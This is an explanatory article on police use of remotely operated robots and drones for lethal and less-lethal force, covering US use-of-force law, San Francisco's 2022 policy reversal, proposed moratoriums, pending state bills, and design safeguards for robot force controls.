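Police use robots more often for "less-lethal" force, which involves weapons such as tear gas that are intended to subdue people but can still kill. Isaacs and colleagues report that police outside the United States have used robots with tear gas, pepper spray and paintballs. In California, officers sometimes use remotely operated robots to force armed suspects out of buildings, according to Newsom's *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024). Neither source reports how often police use robots in these ways or how many people are injured as a result.

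Police have also used robots to disarm people. In 2016 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to take a weapon from a barricaded man. In June 2026 the sheriff's office in Sacramento County, California, published a video of a drone that found a suspect in a cluttered garage and pulled a knife out of his hand with a magnet. Schneier notes in *Robot Police Officers* that the video is set to the *Mission: Impossible* theme. The office chose to publicise a success, and the video can't show how often such an attempt would end with a cut hand.

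People also try to stop police robots. A gunman in a hotel room in Lubbock, Texas, threw a bed sheet over a bomb squad's robot, though TheBlaze reports that this didn't stop it. If a sheet covers the camera of a robot that carries gas, the control unit should prevent the operator from releasing the gas until the view is restored.

Companies are developing further products. Axon paused its plans for a drone with a Taser after public criticism, but Isaacs and colleagues report that it later bought a company whose drones can fire five bursts of noise at 165 decibels. A handgun produces about 140 decibels, and because the scale is logarithmic, the drone's noise has about 18 times the sound pressure. An operator in a quiet control room wouldn't be exposed to that noise.

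The company Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026, using drones that distract a gunman, crash into him or spray an irritant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that the company's demonstrations used motionless dummies in tidy surroundings. A real gunman might shoot at the drone and hit children fleeing behind it, and it is unclear whether the operator can see in that direction.

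### How distance changes the judgement

Officers who shoot someone usually say they feared for their own life or someone else's. A robot operator behind a wall can generally claim only to have feared for someone else's life.

US courts ask whether force was "objectively reasonable", a standard the Supreme Court set out in *Graham v. Connor* in 1989. They consider what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done with the facts known at the time. The main factors are how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person was an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether they were resisting or trying to escape. Courts also make allowance for split-second decisions.

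With a robot, police often don't need to rush the decision to use force. If a man alone in a room points a gun at a robot, he endangers only the machine, and the operator can back it away and keep talking to him. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must consider the events leading up to the use of force as well as the moment of danger. A court could therefore ask why the operator drove the robot up to the man, although the Supreme Court did not decide how much it matters that an officer helped create the danger.

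The argument changes when other people are within the man's reach, as in these invented cases.

| Who is in danger | What police can do without force | Case for deadly force |
|---|---|---|
| Only the robot | Withdraw it, wait, keep talking | Very weak |
| Officers behind a thin wall | Move them back, if he can't then escape | Depends on whether they can move |
| A hostage | Talk, but the danger remains | Strong, if he is about to harm the hostage and the force won't |

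Dallas was closest to the second case. The sentry robot had already let officers move back a little, which weakens the argument that they were in immediate danger. But moving back further might have allowed the escape of a man who had killed five people and said he wanted to kill more. He also claimed to have planted bombs, and police couldn't know at the time that this was false. The killing was therefore probably lawful, but it would be a poor precedent for killing a man who is alone in a house that police have surrounded.

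Borchardt's argument that authority to use deadly force covers any weapon leaves out the people nearby. Although a bullet can miss, an explosion affects everyone close to it, so police need to know much more about the surroundings before using explosives.

The poorer view complicates the legal test. If an operator mistakes a phone for a pistol because the image is unclear, a court may find the mistake reasonable even though a better camera would have prevented it. The standard would then excuse the officer without giving the police force much reason to improve the equipment. Extra time, however, should count against the operator, because someone who could safely have zoomed in or asked a colleague has less excuse for a mistake than an officer in a doorway.

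States can set a stricter test. Since 2020, California has allowed deadly force only when an officer reasonably believes it is necessary, for example to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Killing someone is harder to defend as necessary if the robot could have backed away.

Researchers don't know whether operating a robot from a distance makes officers use force more or less often. An operator who is out of danger may be less likely to fire out of fear. But the Policing Project describes a concern that officers may use force more readily against a person on a screen than against one in front of them. Researchers could test this by showing officers the same staged scenes in person and through a robot, and comparing how often they fire at unarmed people.

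### San Francisco's vote and reversal

San Francisco debated these questions because of Assembly Bill 481, a 2021 California law that requires police to get their local governing body's approval for a policy on military-style equipment before they buy or use it. The city's police had acquired their robots between 2010 and 2017 but had never had a specific rule on using force with them, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172* (2022).

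The department said it had no armed robots and no plans to fit any robots with guns. In extreme cases, a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building or to incapacitate or disorient a dangerous person. Police chief William Scott called this a last resort to save lives during mass violence. Only he and two other senior officers could authorise it.

The draft rule allowed deadly force by robot only when someone's life was in imminent danger and that risk outweighed any other force option. EFF objected that the same passage let police bring robots to any arrest or search, and feared that emergency equipment would come into routine use. The version the city's Board of Supervisors approved was somewhat stricter, judging by the wording in Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023), because it also required that officers had failed to subdue the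 threat with other kinds of force or by calming the situation.

Under the policy, the department classed the explosive charge as an intermediate use of force, but moved it to the highest class if it caused serious injury or death. The operator can't know the outcome before pressing the button, so an interface designer would have to make the control unit handle every charge as deadly force from the start.

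San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy allowing police to use deadly force by robot by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. A week later, after protests, they voted unanimously to ban such force for the time being. One of them, Gordon Mar, said he had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). The board also sent the issue back to a committee and could still allow deadly force in limited cases, according to Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). EFF considers the ban too narrow because it doesn't cover lesser force such as pepper spray. Police in nearby Oakland had proposed a similar policy that October and dropped it within a week.

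### Overuse, a moratorium or a human partner

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that police will overuse force if it becomes easy and carries no risk for them. One killing in ten years doesn't support this prediction so far. However, the Dallas Observer points out that bomb-disposal robots are expensive, and that two Texas police forces paid between $160,000 and $280,000 for theirs. Few forces would blow one up if they had an alternative. A small drone with pepper spray costs far less and can be used again, so the ACLU's argument is stronger for less-lethal force.

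A police force would have to publish figures for all its standoffs, not just count the lives its robots saved, before anyone could judge whether the robots were an improvement. Suppose a force deals with 100 standoffs a year, shoots someone in two of them and uses gas in ten. After it buys gas-carrying robots, it shoots someone in one and uses gas in 30. The robots may have prevented a shooting, but 20 more standoffs now involve gas, including some that might have been resolved by talking.

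The Policing Project calls for a moratorium on both lethal and less-lethal force through robots. Police could not arm a robot for use against people, use one in a way reasonably likely to injure someone, or threaten people with one. The group argues that robotic force is too risky for now because police oversight is weak and the law often shields officers from liability. It also says researchers know too little about how such force affects people.

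The moratorium could last until a task force that included members of affected communities had studied the products, the public's views and the necessary safeguards. The Policing Project argues that even supporters of armed robots should want rules, because an accident could turn the public against rescue robots too.

A moratorium also has drawbacks. A separate proposed rule would bar police robots from intentionally touching people without their consent, except to protect them during a rescue or keep people away from a hazard. It is debatable whether Sacramento's drone would have broken that rule, since its magnet took hold of the knife and not the man. If the rule had ruled out using the drone, the deputies might have had to approach him themselves.

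In *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, Sinclair (2018) proposes that the more autonomous a robot is, the less lethal it should be. Under his rules, a remotely piloted or partly autonomous robot on patrol with a human partner could use force, including deadly force. An autonomous robot working with a human could use less-lethal weapons, but no autonomous police robot should carry weapons intended only to kill.

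A partner beside the robot can notice a hostage or a dropped weapon that the camera misses. But police most want a robot where it's too dangerous for a person to look, as in the Dallas hallway, so the partner may see no more than the operator does. The partner can also be a target, which strengthens the legal case for using force but removes much of the safety the robot was supposed to provide.

Sinclair and the Policing Project agree that liability law should change. Sinclair suggests strict liability for lethal errors by autonomous robots, so that victims could get compensation without proving fault. The Policing Project suggests removing legal immunity when reckless or negligent use of an armed robot injures someone. Either rule would give police forces a financial reason to buy better cameras.

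### Laws and bills at the end of 2026

Some US laws restrict armed police drones. A 2015 North Dakota law bars police from arming drones with lethal weapons, though it allows less-lethal ones, and a 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA has authorised it. Guariglia (2026) was therefore too sweeping about drones in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, which said at the end of November that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. Ground robots have far fewer restrictions, and recent attempts to add some have mostly stalled.

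| Proposal | Effect on police | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2681 | Would have banned armed robots, with no general exemption for police | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| New York State A399 | Doesn't address police use | In committee in May 2026 |
| New York State A7180 and S3049 | Would ban armed, potentially injurious and surveillance robots | In committee |
| New York City Introduction 871 | Would ban armed robots and uses likely to injure people, but excludes drones | In committee since April 2026 |
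| Massachusetts bill | Would restrict armed robots and require a warrant to send a robot into private property, except in emergencies | House passed it in May 2026, Senate had yet to vote |

The California bill came closest to becoming law. Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, backed it, and the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024) listed no known opposition that June. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it would have stopped police from using robots for less-lethal force. DroneXL (2024) reported that the bill's author said late opposition had "blindsided" her. AB 481 remains in force, but it requires only local approval, so a city can still authorize armed robots, as San Francisco briefly did.

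New York's bills are easy to confuse. A399, which would ban firearms, flamethrowers and stun guns on robots, has attracted the most attention, but *I-Team* (2026) notes that it doesn't deal with police. According to Hoodline (2026), the city's proposal would turn an internal police policy into law. Because it excludes drones, it wouldn't prevent the police from using a drone that sprays irritant. The ACLU of Massachusetts says that police in that state would also have to disclose information about their use of robots to the public.

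### Safeguards for a force command

If a city permits force by robot, the control unit should make it as difficult as possible to give an unjustified or accidental command. It should first require confirmation of who the target is, though not necessarily their name. Dallas police knew the man only as "X", but they knew he was the one who had been shooting. The screen could show who identified the target, on what evidence and when. If the target leaves the camera's view for more than a few seconds, somebody should have to confirm the identification again. The operator should also have to state who else could be within range, including people in the next room if the robot would release gas.

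Arming the weapon should be a separate step, with a physical switch that has no other function. Operators already confuse driving the tracks with moving the arm, and the same mistake with a weapon could kill someone. Everyone involved should be able to see whether the weapon is armed, and it should disarm itself after a short time. If a trigger fails, as in Dallas, the screen should display "Command received, weapon did not respond" or "Command not received", because officers need to know whether it is safe to approach.

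Two people should have to authorise the use of force, although this requirement appears to conflict with reliability. Suppose each of two triggers works nine times out of ten, and each officer has a 1 in 100 chance of pressing theirs by mistake.

| Arrangement | Chance that it works when intended | Chance of firing after a mistaken press |
|---|---|---|
| Either trigger is enough | 99% | Up to about 2 in 100 |
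| Both triggers are necessary | 81% | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

Dallas apparently had the first arrangement, since the second trigger was a backup. A designer can avoid most of the conflict by separating permission from delivery, so that two officers must approve the command before it can travel by either of two routes. The second officer should have information the operator lacks, perhaps from a different camera or from the negotiation. A chief who approves a plan an hour ahead can't know whether the man will have put down his gun by the time the plan is carried out.

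The control unit should also disable the trigger when the video freezes or its delay exceeds a limit the police force has set through testing, because delayed video shows people where they used to be. The weapon should disarm if the link is lost, even if the robot continues to drive itself back to the officers.

The negotiator and each of the two authorising officers should be able to abort at any point until the weapon fires. The robot needs a working microphone so that the operator can hear someone surrender, and the operator should stop and listen before giving the final command. Aborting can stop the robot from releasing more gas but can't remove gas already in the room, so the first release should be small.

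Finally, the system should keep the kind of log described earlier, and it should also include audio and any cancelled commands. An outside body should hold a copy from the start, so that journalists and families don't depend on the police to release it years later.

The next table compares these safeguards with published accounts of Dallas and with the draft text and police statement on San Francisco's short-lived policy.

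| Safeguard | Dallas, 2016 | San Francisco, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed target and surroundings | Police identified the gunman, but students were still in the building | Required an imminent risk to life, no specific check |
| Separate arming step | None described | None mentioned |
| Two-person authorisation | The chief approved the plan, then either of two officers could trigger it | One of three senior officers had to approve |
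| Link-quality limit | None described | None mentioned |
| Abort | None described | None mentioned |
| Full record | Body-camera video, largely unreleased until 2021 | Annual report on equipment use under AB 481 |

The San Francisco policy specified who could approve deadly force and when, but not how the controls should work. An operator could have complied with it while using a single unguarded button and a video link that kept freezing. Dallas police told the Dallas Observer in 2023 that state law still lets them use a robot with a bomb. The rules they described covered sending robots to talk to suspects and enter unsecured areas, but included no technical safeguards for an explosive.
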